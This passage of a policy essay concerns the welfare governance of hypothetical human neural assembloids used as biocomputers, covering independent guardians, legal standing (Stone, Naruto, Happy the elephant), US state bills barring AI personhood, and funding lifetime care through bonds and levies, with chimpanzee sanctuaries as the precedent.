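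People who oppose all such research would want the guardian to refuse every time. If a legislature agrees with them, it should ban the research openly, since a guardian who must always refuse would have the same effect as a ban and would also have to be paid.

When there isn't enough evidence about welfare, a guardian could follow a more modest rule of keeping exposure low and preferring changes that the company can reverse. The guardian could do this without knowing what the assembloid feels. The rule could still be wrong, but it makes a large, lasting mistake less likely. As researchers learned what was good for such tissue, the guardian could base decisions more on its best interests.

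### Whether a trained response is a preference

Training an assembloid to answer yes or no wouldn't remove the need to guess what it wants, though a company might claim that it does. The company could train the tissue to fire in one region for more stimulation and in another for less, then have software report the result as yes or no. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (Wolfson, 2026) explains the problem with taking such answers from an AI system at face value. A thermostat also "refuses" to turn on the heating when a room is warm enough. Whether a system's "no" is a real refusal is part of what consciousness research is trying to find out, so researchers can't assume it.

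A preference can still count if it came from training. People's tastes depend on their upbringing, and a dog trained to enjoy a game may really enjoy it. But we have independent reasons to think a dog feels things. In the assembloid's case, the company would choose the training signals and the software that interpreted the response, and would earn money if the answer was yes.

A better test would reverse the controls. Suppose firing in region A brings less stimulation and firing in region B brings more, and the tissue settles into firing in A. An independent scientist then swaps the two effects without changing anything else. If the tissue keeps firing in A, it probably learned a habit. If it gradually moves to B, and so gets less stimulation again, its activity depends on how much stimulation it brings. That would be more interesting, but an adaptive controller in a factory could pass the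 same test without feeling anything.

If the system consistently shifts away from a kind of stimulation, the guardian should pause and investigate, much as researchers in England must stop when an adult appears to object. The guardian should never count an apparent request for more stimulation as consent. Similarly, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) lets a review board proceed without the agreement of a child who is too limited to be consulted, but it doesn't treat the child's silence as agreement. A rival could still abuse the rule about pausing by training tissue to avoid harmless pulses, so someone independent should repeat the test before the guardian relies on the result.

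### A mandate for the invented case

A tribunal would be more independent than the regulator in appointing a guardian, who may need to criticise the regulator's decisions. Jowitt (2024), in *The Moral and Legal Status of Human Neural Organoids*, reports that judges in several countries think they lack the expertise and authority to settle questions of legal status. A tribunal could avoid those questions if the statute gave a guardian to every system that the committee had classed as a sentience candidate. The tribunal would then only have to choose a suitable person.

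The mandate below uses illustrative numbers.

1. The tribunal appoints one guardian and a deputy for three years, and both stay in office until their successors start.
2. Neither may have worked for the lab, the company, the customer or the funder in the past three years, or own shares in any of them. Neither may sit on the review committee, which has to consider patients as well.
3. A levy on all operators pays the guardian a fixed fee, whatever the guardian decides. No guardian handles more than ten projects.
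4. The guardian may read every log, visit without notice and question the carer and the lab.
5. The company needs the guardian's consent to increase the strength, length or unpredictability of stimulation, add a brain region or robot body, or transfer the tissue. The guardian can't permit anything that the committee or the licence forbids. Ending the system's life needs rules of its own.
6. The guardian follows good evidence about the assembloid's welfare where there is any. Otherwise, the guardian keeps exposure low and prefers reversible changes.
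7. Before the guardian agrees to an increase, an advocate chosen by the tribunal argues against it. The guardian must answer in writing.
8. Only the tribunal can remove the guardian, for neglect, bias or a hidden interest. An unwelcome decision is not enough.
9. The guardian publishes every consent and refusal once a year, and the regulator publishes a list of sentience candidates with the name of each one's guardian.

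The public list is a response to the AIDS trials, in which nobody kept count. The annual report would also show if a guardian had agreed to everything.

Guardianship costs money, and the tissue probably feels nothing. A guardian who spent five days a year on the assembloid at £500 a day would cost £2,500. At a 1% chance of sentience, that is worth paying only if the guardian would spare a sentient assembloid harm valued at more than £250,000 a year. The expense is hard to justify for a single assembloid. But if the company ran 100 identical assembloids in the same study, one guardian could make the same decision for all of them, and the break-even value would fall to £2,500 a year for each. Regulators should therefore appoint guardians for projects rather than for individual dishes, and should not appoint them for systems that are only investigation priorities.

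### A request to double the stimulation

Suppose the study gives the assembloid four hours of ordinary stimulation a day, plus the ten minutes of unpredictable stimulation that the licence allows. The company asks to double both. It points out that the study would then take 90 days instead of 180, and the totals would stay the same, at 720 hours of ordinary stimulation and 30 hours of unpredictable. The customer would get its results sooner, and the company could rent out the equipment again.

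The guardian ignores the rental income and lets the committee judge the value of faster results. The equal total hours are relevant, but the guardian can conclude little from them, because if suffering built up during a session, one eight-hour session could be much worse than two four-hour sessions.

The guardian then asks the carer for the logs. They show that activity takes about three hours to return to its usual range after a four-hour session. The company has never tried a longer session, so nobody knows how long recovery would take after eight hours. Two four-hour sessions, each followed by three hours of recovery, would take 14 hours and leave ten undisturbed.

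The company adds that the assembloid has learned to fire in a way that brings more stimulation. The guardian disregards this because the company trained the response.

The DishBrain experiment gives one hint about what the tissue might find unpleasant. Its cultures changed their firing in a way that made unpredictable stimulation less frequent. This doesn't show that they disliked the stimulation, but no comparable evidence suggests that it is good for neurons. The guardian therefore refuses to double it, since the only loss from refusing is time.

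Ordinary stimulation is harder to decide on, because too little might be as bad as too much. The guardian is inclined to allow a 14-day trial of six hours a day, in two three-hour sessions. The program would return to four hours a day if recovery after either session took longer than three hours on any two days.

The advocate objects that a normal recovery time doesn't prove that the assembloid felt no distress, and that the trial would expose it to more stimulation mainly to suit a customer. The guardian accepts the first point but replies that it applies equally to the current four hours. The second is harder to answer, so the guardian reduces the trial to seven days and requires the company to explain what it would learn from the trial.

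The trial is still an increase, so the full committee and the regulator must approve it before it starts. If activity recovers normally, the company can apply for a longer trial, but the guardian won't treat a normal recording as proof that the assembloid is content. If recovery slows, the carer restores the old schedule at once, and the company has to finish the study in 180 days.

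## Deciding who may go to court

In the invented case, the guardian refused to let the company double the assembloid's unpredictable stimulation. Suppose the company disables the automatic cut-off and doubles it anyway, from ten minutes a day to twenty. This breaks the licence, but the guardian's mandate doesn't include the power to sue. Unless someone can sue and does, the company can ignore the guardian whenever the extra rent makes it worthwhile.

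### A breach with no claimant

Civil courts mostly act only when an injured party sues, as a tenant might when a landlord lets a roof leak. In the hypothetical case, the customer gets its results sooner, the lab no longer has the tissue, and the donor has never heard of the company, so none of them has an obvious reason to sue. If the assembloid can feel, which nobody has shown, it is the only party the breach could have hurt, but it can't instruct a lawyer.

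Standing is the right to bring a particular complaint before a court. Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold legal rights or duties in one's own name. A legal person can lack standing, as you would if you tried to sue your neighbour's employer for underpaying her. The law can also let someone bring a case over harm to an animal or thing that isn't a legal person, as when a prosecutor charges a man with starving his dog.

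Christopher Stone, an American law professor, described the same gap for nature in his 1972 article *Should Trees Have Standing?* A landowner downstream could sue a factory for polluting a stream, but only over his own losses. The court would weigh those losses against the factory's costs and ignore the damage to the stream. If he won, he could take the money and let the pollution continue.

Stone proposed giving the stream legal rights, meaning that someone could sue in its name, the court would count the damage to the stream itself, and any remedy would benefit it. A court-appointed guardian would bring the case. He answered people who found this absurd by pointing out that giving rights to children, women and enslaved people had once seemed unthinkable too. That history is a reason to consider the proposal, but many ideas that seem unthinkable are in fact bad.

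He also answered critics who asked how a guardian could know what a natural object needs. He could tell from dry, yellowing grass that his lawn needed water, and he could be more certain of that than a government lawyer could be that "the United States" wanted to appeal. This approach works for lawns and streams, but nobody knows what the comparable signs of need would be in an assembloid. A guardian could still prove that the company had exceeded ten minutes a day.

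### Three ways to bring a case

A legislature could make the system a legal person and let a representative sue in its name. The court would then have to consider the system's own interests, and nobody would need to find a human victim. But the legislature would also have to decide which other rights came with that status and whether anyone could sue the system. Liebman (2026) warns in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that personhood for AI could shield the people behind it from liability. A company could likewise avoid liability by leaving it with a biocomputer that had no money to pay damages.

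Engineered tissue raises a problem that elephants and rivers don't, because an operator can cut an assembloid in two, fuse it with another or link six cultures electronically. If each system were a legal person, a court might have to decide whether the claimant still existed before hearing the claim.

A statute could instead let a named body or any citizen sue over the breach. The US Clean Water Act lets citizens sue polluters after 60 days' notice, unless the government is already diligently pursuing the case in court. Such suits are useful when a regulator is short of staff or too friendly with the industry. But campaigners could choose cases for publicity, and a company could sue to delay a competitor.

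The US Supreme Court held in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) that even a citizen whom Congress has allowed to sue in federal court must show a concrete injury of their own. Animal campaigners have sometimes met this test by finding a visitor distressed by an animal's conditions. In 1998 a federal appeals court let Marc Jurnove challenge the rules on keeping primates because he regularly visited a zoo and had seen a chimpanzee living alone there. This approach would be hard to use for an assembloid in a locked laboratory, because it has no visitors and its remote customers see only data.

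England's rules are looser. Anyone may bring a private prosecution unless a statute prevents it, and the RSPCA has long used this power against people who mistreat animals. But prosecutions in England under the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. Parliament would have to choose one of these models for hybrid systems. Requiring consent would stop a campaigner from prosecuting every technical breach, but it would also let officials block a good case.

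Finally, the legislature could let only the regulator go to court. The regulator has the logs, understands the equipment and can treat similar companies alike. It also has its own sanctions, so many cases would never reach a court. But it might do nothing, as happened for months at Envigo's beagle farm.

### The monkey and the elephants

In 2011 a macaque in Indonesia, later called Naruto, took photographs of itself with David Slater's camera. The campaign group PETA sued Slater for infringing Naruto's copyright. It claimed to be Naruto's "next friend", meaning someone who sues on behalf of a party who can't. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), a federal appeals court ruled against PETA. It held that PETA had not shown any special relationship with Naruto, and that federal law did not let next friends represent animals without permission from Congress. It also held that the Copyright Act did not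 authorise animals to sue.

The court did accept, because of its earlier decision about whales and navy sonar, that the Constitution does not stop animals from having standing. Congress could therefore authorise suits in the name of a hybrid system, provided it said so clearly. Congress should also name who would represent the system. The judges suspected PETA, which had settled with Slater while the appeal was pending, of using Naruto for its own purposes. An independent guardian would be less open to that suspicion.

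The case of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, concerned captivity rather than copyright. In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, petitioned for a writ of habeas corpus, an old procedure that requires a jailer to justify holding someone. In 2022 New York's highest court rejected the petition by five votes to two. Jowitt (2023), in *On the Legal Status of Human Cerebral Organoids*, picks out four reasons in Chief Judge DiFiore's majority opinion:

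- habeas corpus is for human beings;
- a being that can't bear duties can't hold rights;
- recognising Happy's rights would destabilise society;
- the legislature should decide.

Jowitt thinks only the last of these reasons carries any weight. New York's constitution refers to persons, so the first reason assumes the answer to the question before the court. Children hold rights before they can bear duties. The risk of upheaval doesn't show what the law is. The majority's defenders can reply that children belong to a species whose adults normally bear duties, but they would then have to explain why species should matter. That explanation would be hard to apply to an assembloid, which consists of human cells but is not a human being.

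Judges Wilson and Rivera dissented. Wilson argued that judges had always adapted the common law to new knowledge, which now included knowledge of what elephants can do. Rivera accused the majority of "question begging in its purest form". Both thought the court had avoided its job by leaving the matter to legislators.

The majority also observed that the petition asked to move Happy to a sanctuary, not to set her free, and took this as a sign that habeas corpus didn't fit. Habeas corpus fits an assembloid even less well, because an assembloid has no natural habitat and would die outside its incubator. Its guardian would want a court to change what the company does to the tissue, not to release it.

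In January 2025 Colorado's supreme court unanimously refused similar relief for five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. The state's habeas law protects a "person", and the court held that an elephant isn't one, however sophisticated its mind. On that reasoning, proof that an assembloid could suffer would not get it into court. With better tests of consciousness, legislators would know whom to protect, but there might still be no one with the right to bring a case.

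In 2016 an Argentine judge, María Alejandra Mauricio, took the opposite view and granted habeas corpus for Cecilia, a chimpanzee who lived alone in a concrete enclosure at the zoo in Mendoza. She held that Cecilia was a non-human legal person with basic rights and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil. Cecilia arrived there the next year. The case shows that a court can use habeas corpus to improve an animal's living conditions.

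But the judge could send Cecilia to people who knew how to look after chimpanzees, and nobody knows how to look after an assembloid. A court could at most restore the cut-off, stop a program or move the tissue to another operator.

### Could an organoid be a legal person?

Legal systems recognise two kinds of legal person. A natural person is a human being, and a juridical person is anything else the law treats as a person, such as a company. Kataoka and colleagues think earlier writers focused too much on whether an organoid could be a natural person and neglected whether it could be a juridical one.

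Andrea Lavazza and Federico Gustavo Pizzetti make the argument for natural personhood. Many countries treat people as dead once their brains have irreversibly stopped working, so an organoid with the relevant brain activity might count as a living person. Critics reply that brain death matters because the brain no longer holds the body together as one organism. No current organoid can hold a body together, and organoids have never been born.

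Kataoka and colleagues accept both replies for now but expect them to weaken, because researchers have grown brainstem organoids and are trying to connect organoids to simple bodies. They also cite the US Born-Alive Infants Protection Act of 2002, which counts a newborn with a heartbeat as a person at any stage of development. The Act gives only weak support for treating an organoid as a person, because it requires an infant to have left its mother's body.

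Juridical personhood is more plausible, though it depends on why the law treats companies as persons. If a company is a person because it represents a group of stakeholders, an organoid doesn't qualify, since it isn't made of stakeholders. If a company is a person because of its own characteristics, an organoid might qualify once it could feel pleasure or pain. If personhood is a useful fiction, a legislature could grant it to anything for a good enough purpose. On this last view, the regulator should ask whether personhood would achieve anything that a simpler rule on standing couldn't.

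The paper also argues that an organoid that felt nothing could still gain personhood because of how people regard it, as the Whanganui River did. In two interview studies, people tended to see brain organoids as morally distinct. But public feeling is a poor guide to welfare, because it might favour tissue that looked like a small brain over a flat culture on a chip, whatever either felt.

In 2021, a federal court in Ohio let lawyers for a group of Colombian hippos question two American experts for a case in Colombia. The paper reports that the court recognised the hippos as juridical persons, but the order only allowed the questioning and did not examine whether a hippo is a person, so it is a weaker precedent than the paper suggests.

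Lavazza and Pizzetti object that making detached human tissue a legal person would equate it with whole human beings and so reduce human dignity. Kataoka and colleagues reply that companies are legal persons too, and nobody thinks this insults humanity. This reply works as long as the law distinguishes legal persons of this kind from natural persons. Kataoka and colleagues concede that it would fail if an organoid became a natural person.

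Jowitt draws a different lesson from animal law. He thinks the judges accepted that Happy had moral claims but left her without help because the law classed her as property, and he wants regulators to settle the status of organoids before the same happens to them. He supports protection like that of the 1986 Act as a minimum, but considers it too weak because organoids would still be property. He recommends a broad public inquiry, like the one Mary Warnock led before Britain passed its law on embryo research.

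Søren Holm and Jonathan Lewis disagree that ownership is the problem. They see no legal difficulty in owning a conscious organoid, because people already own conscious beings as pets and livestock. Jowitt answers that the law fails those animals too.

Jowitt probably reads too much into the Happy judgment, because judges can agree that an elephant deserves good care without accepting that she has moral rights. New York's cruelty laws also protected Happy even though the zoo owned her. But Holm and Lewis's point about ownership leaves open who would enforce the rules for an organoid. A statute could give a guardian standing to enforce them while letting the company keep ownership of the tissue.

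### State laws against AI personhood

New York's judges told the lawyers for Happy the elephant to persuade the legislature. Three months earlier, Idaho's legislature had barred personhood for animals, AI and much else. Liebman uses such laws to argue that judges shouldn't leave questions of personhood to legislators.

He found that the agriculture industry had raised the issue with the Idaho bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, and that she warned colleagues about robot sex workers with employment rights. Her first draft barred "animals" and "inanimate objects" from personhood, terms that might have included humans and companies, so she had to submit another version.

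According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI personhood, declare AI non-conscious, or do both. Some supporters have religious reasons, and many want to stop companies from blaming their machines. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, told Public Radio Tulsa that a company might try to blame its self-driving car for a crash (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*). His worry is sensible, and the operator's duty proposed for the invented case would also address it by holding an organisation responsible.

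The table gives the latest recorded status of seven of these measures and includes an assessment of whether they would cover an assembloid of human neurons on a chip. No court has decided that question.

| State | Status | What the text covers | Would it cover the assembloid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since July 2022 | Environmental elements, AI, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects | Doubtful, because living human tissue fits none of these clearly |
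| Utah | In force since May 2024 | AI, inanimate objects, nonhuman animals and a long list of natural things | Arguable, because of a catch-all for other living things |
| North Dakota | Became law in 2023 | A general definition of "person", with no ban | No |
| Tennessee | Reportedly signed in April 2026 | AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines | The chip, but probably not the neurons |
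| Oklahoma | Passed the House in March 2026; apparently not enacted | AI and other "non-human inanimate objects" | Only if a court counted it as AI |
| Missouri | In a Senate committee in March 2026 | AI, which it would declare nonsentient | Only if a court counted it as AI |
| Ohio | Pending in June 2026 | AI, which it would declare nonsentient | Only if a court counted it as AI |

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts North Dakota among the states that have ruled out AI personhood, but Liebman notes that legislators removed the ban before passing the bill. The article also lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it. Bills were pending in South Carolina and Washington.

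Oklahoma's House approved its bill 94 to 2. LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) records no step after 21 April. In June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on AI in schools as one of the state's few AI regulations, and reported that Maynard hoped to revive some of his ideas.

Utah's law has the most detailed definitions. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. After listing things that can't be legal persons, the law adds "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being". A company could argue that this phrase covers human neurons, because they are living things but not a human being. A guardian could reply that biologists classify organisms, and a piece of tissue isn't one. The guardian has the better reading but would gain little from it, because tissue outside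 the ban is still not a legal person. A rat with a human transplant is plainly a nonhuman animal, so the ban would apply to it.

*Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that Utah also has a policy of treating unborn and born persons as equals in their right to life, so the state's concern isn't limited to beings with mature brains. But an assembloid can't grow into a baby, so this policy is unlikely to help it.

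These laws mostly leave a regulator free to act. Utah bars courts, legislatures and rule-making agencies from granting or recognising "legal personhood", which it defines as the legal rights and obligations of a person. A regulator could still fine the company for breaking its licence without treating the assembloid as a person, because it would be enforcing the company's own obligations. Utah can punish someone for cruelty to a dog on the same basis.

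If Utah's ban covered the assembloid, the state's courts could not let a guardian sue in the assembloid's name. They might also refuse to appoint a guardian under the ordinary law, which provides guardians for people. The legislature could avoid both problems by creating a public office whose holder sues in her own name. Idaho placed its ban in the part of its code on who can be a party to a lawsuit, so the same drafting should work there.

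Challengers read Utah's law more broadly. When it asked the court to dismiss their case, the State of Utah (2025) summarised their complaint as alleging that the law bars "any legal right" for anything outside our species. If they are right, a statute giving the assembloid a right to care would be risky, and legislators should impose a duty on the company instead. The state also argued that the challengers lacked standing.

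Declaring AI nonsentient could weaken a welfare duty more than denying AI personhood would. If a state declared all AI nonsentient and a court decided that a biocomputer was AI, the company could argue that the law barred reviewers from classing its tissue as a sentience candidate. A court could plausibly decide this, since the European Commission already reads the EU's definition of AI to include biological computing. The simplest solution is to exclude living neural tissue from any such declaration.

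The Missouri and Ohio bills would also make people responsible for harm that AI causes. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reports that Missouri's bill would hold the owner or user responsible. These provisions don't cover harm to the AI itself, so they would neither create a welfare duty nor prevent one.

A later legislature can repeal such laws, so The Regulatory Review goes too far in objecting that they close the question permanently. Utah's law names the legislature among the bodies it binds, but one legislature generally can't stop the next from changing an ordinary statute. Until the law is changed, though, Utah judges would have to follow the ban even if scientists found good evidence of suffering.

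### Three versions of the lawsuit

The invented company is in England, so no American ban applies. The guardian has found from the logs that the breach has gone on for a week.

If Parliament had made the assembloid a legal person, the guardian could sue in its name as its litigation friend, the English term for someone who conducts a case for a party who can't. She could ask for an order restoring the cut-off, and perhaps for damages. But a claimant's litigation friend normally promises to pay the other side's costs if the claim fails. Few guardians on £2,500 a year would risk that, so public funds would have to cover those costs. The company could also try to gain time by arguing that the tissue should never have become a person.

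If the regulator alone could act against the company, the guardian would send it the logs. A good regulator would order the company to stop that afternoon. If it did nothing, the guardian could ask the High Court to review its failure to act. She would need the court's permission and a sufficient interest in the matter, and her appointment should establish that interest. But the judge would consider only whether the regulator had acted lawfully. A regulator that gave a plausible reason for waiting would probably win, and the stimulation could continue in the meantime.

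If any citizen could sue, a charity or a former employee could bring the case instead of the guardian. But they would first need to learn about the breach, and the logs are confidential. An American-style notice period of 60 days would also be too long, because the extra ten minutes a day would add up to ten hours.

It is better to let the guardian sue in her own name, after the regulator has had a chance to act. The regulator could have two working days to stop the breach or explain in writing why it won't. After that, the guardian could ask a court to order compliance, and would have to prove only that the company broke a limit. The levy on operators would pay her legal costs, and she would be personally liable only if she acted in bad faith.

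The guardian should have the right to sue over breaches of the licence and of her own refusals. This right should not let her reopen the committee's decision to approve the epilepsy study, because she could then block any research she disliked. If she thinks new evidence has undermined the approval, she can ask the committee to reconsider it.

If the guardian fails to act, Parliament could let a named animal welfare or medical ethics charity ask the tribunal to direct or replace her. Anyone else, including the company's night staff, could report a breach to her or to the charity, and the law would protect employees from dismissal for doing so. The company would face fewer lawsuits than if every citizen could sue, but it could not avoid one just by winning over the guardian.

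## Paying for care and deciding how a system's life ends

The duty to look after the assembloid is most likely to lapse when the money runs out because a grant has ended, the company has failed or customers have lost interest. The tissue may still be alive by then. A court can order the hypothetical company to restore the cut-off, but it can't make a bankrupt company pay the carer.

### Tissue that outlasts its project

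Researchers usually discard organoids when an experiment ends (Nautilus, *The Remarkable Lives of 5-Year-Old Brain Organoids*), so most never live long enough to cause this problem. Until recently, the oldest on record had lived for 694 days. *Human brain organoids record the passage of time over multiple years* (Faravelli, Antón-Bolaños and colleagues, 2026) describes cortical organoids that survived for more than five years. Each is about the size of a peppercorn and has more than a million cells, not all of them neurons.

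A standard American federal research grant lasts five years at most, so lab-grown brain tissue can outlive the grant that funds it. Harvard FAS's *Lab-grown brain ‘organoids’ set longevity record* lists seven federal grants that supported the work. It calls the upkeep "difficult and expensive" and says the lab has no plans to continue just to extend the record.

Nobody has shown that these organoids feel anything. Paola Arlotta, who runs the lab, told Scientific American that even faint consciousness was "highly, highly, highly unlikely" (*‘Mini brains’ kept alive for years appear to age like real brains*). The organoids' age gives little reason to disagree with her, because their neurons began to lose their signals after about a year, according to The Transmitter's *Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule*. But a later batch, grown in a different nutrient fluid, had more neurons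 and stronger activity at one year and was still firing in bursts at two. A regulator therefore can't assume that the tissue's activity will fade before the money for its care runs out.

### Who pays for retired chimpanzees

The United States has already had to pay to care for research subjects that outlived the research. In 1986 the NIH began breeding chimpanzees, mainly for AIDS research. Scientists later found macaques more useful, which left the government with hundreds of chimpanzees it no longer needed, some of which could live past 60.

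U.S. Congress' *Chimpanzee Health Improvement, Maintenance, and Protection Act* (2000) created a sanctuary system to provide lifetime care for surplus research chimpanzees. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on Signing the Chimpanzee Health Improvement, Maintenance, and Protection Act*, called this care a "moral obligation", though he had reservations about the bill. The system must take every surplus chimpanzee the federal government owns. Private owners can give up ownership of theirs to the system, but they may have to pay a fee, and the government can refuse an animal if there is no room or its records are incomplete. The sanctuary may not discharge a chimpanzee, and may kill one only if death is in that animal's interests. The Act originally let researchers take animals back in special circumstances, but Congress removed that exception in 2007, according to Counsel Stack's *Sanctuary system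 for surplus chimpanzees*.

Chimp Haven, a non-profit organisation in Louisiana, runs the sanctuary. The Act requires it to raise 10% of the set-up costs and 25% of the running costs from non-federal sources, and the federal government pays the rest. Congress also sensibly asked for a report on whether private users of these chimpanzees had ever had to pay fees or contribute to an endowment for the animals' later care, but it did so years after most of them were born.

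The Act capped total federal spending on the sanctuary at $30 million, which was far too little for animals that live so long. Akst reports in *Chimp Retirement on Hold* that the retirement of 60 chimpanzees stalled while Congress delayed changing the cap. In 2013 Congress replaced the cap with yearly sums, which fell from $12.4 million in 2014 to $9.4 million in 2018, according to PolicyRisk.

The cost of care varies widely. GAO's *NIH Chimpanzee Management Program* (2016), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the NIH paid between $41 and $61 per chimpanzee per day at four facilities. Chimp Haven was the cheapest for the NIH, probably because donors paid part of the bill. The cost per animal can rise as animals die, since the survivors still need a building and a vet. *Tragic Deaths of Five Alamogordo Chimps Revealed*, by the campaign group Species Unite, reports that the daily cost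 per chimpanzee at a facility in Alamogordo, New Mexico, rose from $129.16 to $229.90 in a year. The group considers the rise unexplained, but a shrinking population may account for some of it.

Donors now pay for a large part of the sanctuary system. Chimp Haven's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) shows $5.76 million from the federal contract and $5.04 million from charity, not counting money for building. Care for its 301 chimpanzees cost $7.92 million, or about $72 per chimpanzee per day.

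The government also misjudged how long the chimpanzees would live. One official estimate had them largely dying out by 2036, based on a guessed average age of 21 and a maximum lifespan of 50. *Projected Extinction Year and Lifetime Maintenance Costs of Captive Former Biomedical Research* (2025) instead applied survival rates for each age and sex, and put the last death in 2062. It estimated that caring for the NIH's remaining chimpanzees would cost about $148 million at current prices, or $229 million with inflation. The study found that the daily rate affected the total more than the number of animals did, so a regulator should check an operator's running costs as carefully as its forecast of how long the tissue will live.

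### The chimpanzees judged too frail to move

In 2019 the NIH decided that dozens of chimpanzees at Alamogordo were too frail to travel to the sanctuary. Its test was whether a move would "severely and irreversibly accelerate deterioration" of an animal's health. When the NIH consulted the public on this policy, people who wanted frail animals to stay pointed to their familiar carers and lifelong companions. Others said that the quality of a chimpanzee's remaining life mattered more than its length, and that hundreds had already travelled safely.

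Humane World Action Fund (2024), a campaign group that sued the NIH, says that the vet who first judged the animals too frail worked for Charles River Laboratories, the company the NIH was paying to keep them. That is a good reason to get a second opinion from someone with no stake in the decision, though it doesn't prove the vet was wrong. The NIH had accepted that principle for cases where two facilities disagreed.

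In December 2022 a federal judge ruled that the CHIMP Act required the NIH to move all the Alamogordo chimpanzees. The NIH dropped its appeal in March 2024, according to Humane World Action Fund. It agreed to move them that November, but because of staffing rather than the ruling. More than half of their carers expected to leave by the following July, and the NIH doubted that it could find replacements in such a remote place (Michigan Public's *Frail chimps headed from New Mexico to Louisiana sanctuary* (2024)).

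Twenty-one chimpanzees reached the sanctuary, and another, Patricia, died during the move, probably from the anaesthetic. Michigan Public's *Aging former research chimps move to Chimp Haven* (2025) reports that the others travelled without anaesthesia and were doing well. That suggests the NIH was too cautious, but the report came only a few months after the first move, and the NIH's advisers had treated any death within six months of arrival as possibly caused by the move.

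### Ways to set money aside

If the invented company failed, an English liquidator would have to raise as much as possible for its creditors. The chip would have some resale value, but the assembloid would mostly be an expense. Liquidators can disclaim property that costs more than it is worth, and in 1999 the Court of Appeal held that this included a waste company's licence and the duties attached to it. A welfare licence could be disclaimed in the same way unless Parliament prevented it. Even if the duty of care survived, it would not provide the money for carers' wages, so that money has to be held where creditors can't claim it.

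One way to secure money for care is a bond, which is cash or a bank guarantee that the company hands over before work starts and forfeits if it doesn't provide the care. American coal companies must post bonds to pay for restoring the land they mine. Some states accepted large companies' own promises instead, and several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. The regulator should therefore insist on cash or a guarantee from an independent bank. The main drawbacks are that a bond ties up money a start-up needs and that its size depends on a guess about how long the tissue will live.

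A trust settles who controls the money. Many Americans leave money in trust for a pet, and state laws usually let a court appoint someone to enforce the trust, since the pet can't. In 1889 an English court upheld a gift for the upkeep of a dead man's horses and hounds even though nobody could enforce it. Judges have been reluctant to extend such exceptions, so Parliament would need to authorise a trust for hybrid systems and let the guardian enforce it. Parliament would also need to decide who gets any leftover money, because that person gains if the tissue dies early.

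Insurance suits events that probably won't happen, such as a fire that destroys the incubator. The end of a project is almost certain, so an insurer would charge roughly the full cost of care plus a profit. Insurers also have no past cases on which to base a price, and a failing company may stop paying its premiums just before it needs the cover.

An industry levy spreads the cost. British travel firms pay £2.50 for each customer on a protected package holiday into a fund that brings people home if a tour operator collapses. A similar fund could take over assembloids whose operators had failed. But careful companies would be paying for careless ones, and with only five operators, the failure of the largest could empty the fund.

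The best arrangement would combine a bond for each project, held in trust, with a small levy to support systems that live longer than their bonds can cover. Companies would pay first, though taxpayers may still have to pay in the end, as they do for the chimpanzees.

### A bond for the invented case

Suppose caring for the assembloid without any experiments costs £10,000 a year for five years, with each payment due at the end of the year. If the fund earns 3% a year, it needs less than £50,000 at the start, because the money grows while it waits. The first payment needs £10,000 / 1.03, or about £9,709, and the fifth needs £10,000 / 1.03⁵, or about £8,626. All five together need

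£10,000 × (1 − 1.03⁻⁵) / 0.03 ≈ £45,800.

The table shows what happens if the tissue lives for seven years, as some of the Harvard organoids did, or if costs rise by 5% a year after the first payment.

| Assumption | Needed at the start | Shortfall with a £45,800 bond |
|---|---|---|
| Five years, steady costs | £45,800 | None |
| Five years, rising costs | £50,500 | £4,700 |
| Seven years, steady costs | £62,300 | £16,500 |
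| Seven years, rising costs | £72,100 | £26,300 |

With rising costs, the fund would run out during the fifth year. A regulator relying on the old record of 694 days might have asked for only enough to cover two years, about £19,100. The regulator should recalculate the bond every year and require the company to top it up, so that it always covers the next five years or the longest life then thought likely, whichever is shorter. If the company can't do so, the regulator learns that the company is in trouble while there is still money for care.

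### Continued care, transfer or cooling

When the epilepsy study ends, the company could simply keep feeding the assembloid. This avoids an irreversible mistake, but if the assembloid can feel, it might find a lack of stimulation unpleasant.

It could also transfer the tissue to another operator. The new operator should receive the full recordings, because it could not otherwise tell whether the tissue's activity had changed. During the move, a jolt or a drop in temperature could kill cells or break their contact with the electrodes. A charity might take the tissue if no company wanted it, but regulators shouldn't count on that. In 2002 the charity Save the Chimps rescued more than 250 chimpanzees from a failing private laboratory in Alamogordo, but only because a donor gave it millions of dollars. The Alamogordo case also suggests transferring tissue while the people who know it are still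 there to help.

Cooling might make the tissue dormant. Surgeons sometimes cool patients to about 18°C, until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients later wake up. This works for up to about an hour, but an assembloid might need storage for years. In 2024 a team at Fudan University reported that brain organoids could survive up to 18 months of freezing and become active again after thawing. Freezing may not work for a large assembloid on a chip, because thick tissue freezes unevenly and ice can tear cells.

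If freezing did work, it would suit the guardian's preference for reversible changes, but it could also become a way to put off a decision forever. Britain lets people store frozen embryos for up to 55 years but makes them renew their consent every ten. A licence to store an assembloid could also need renewing every ten years, with the storage and one attempt at thawing paid for in advance.

The digital part of the system is much easier to keep than the living tissue. The company can copy its software, settings and logs and store them on a disk for decades. The tissue keeps changing, and DNA in the Harvard organoids gathered chemical marks of age much as DNA in a developing brain does. Loading the old software onto a new culture would not bring back the original culture, because the new neurons would have formed different connections.

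In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This costs little because stored weights, unlike living cells, don't need to be fed. A biocomputer company could make the same promise about its software, but that would protect the part of the system that almost certainly feels nothing. Such a promise would also give no protection if the company failed.

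### Killing and whether it does harm

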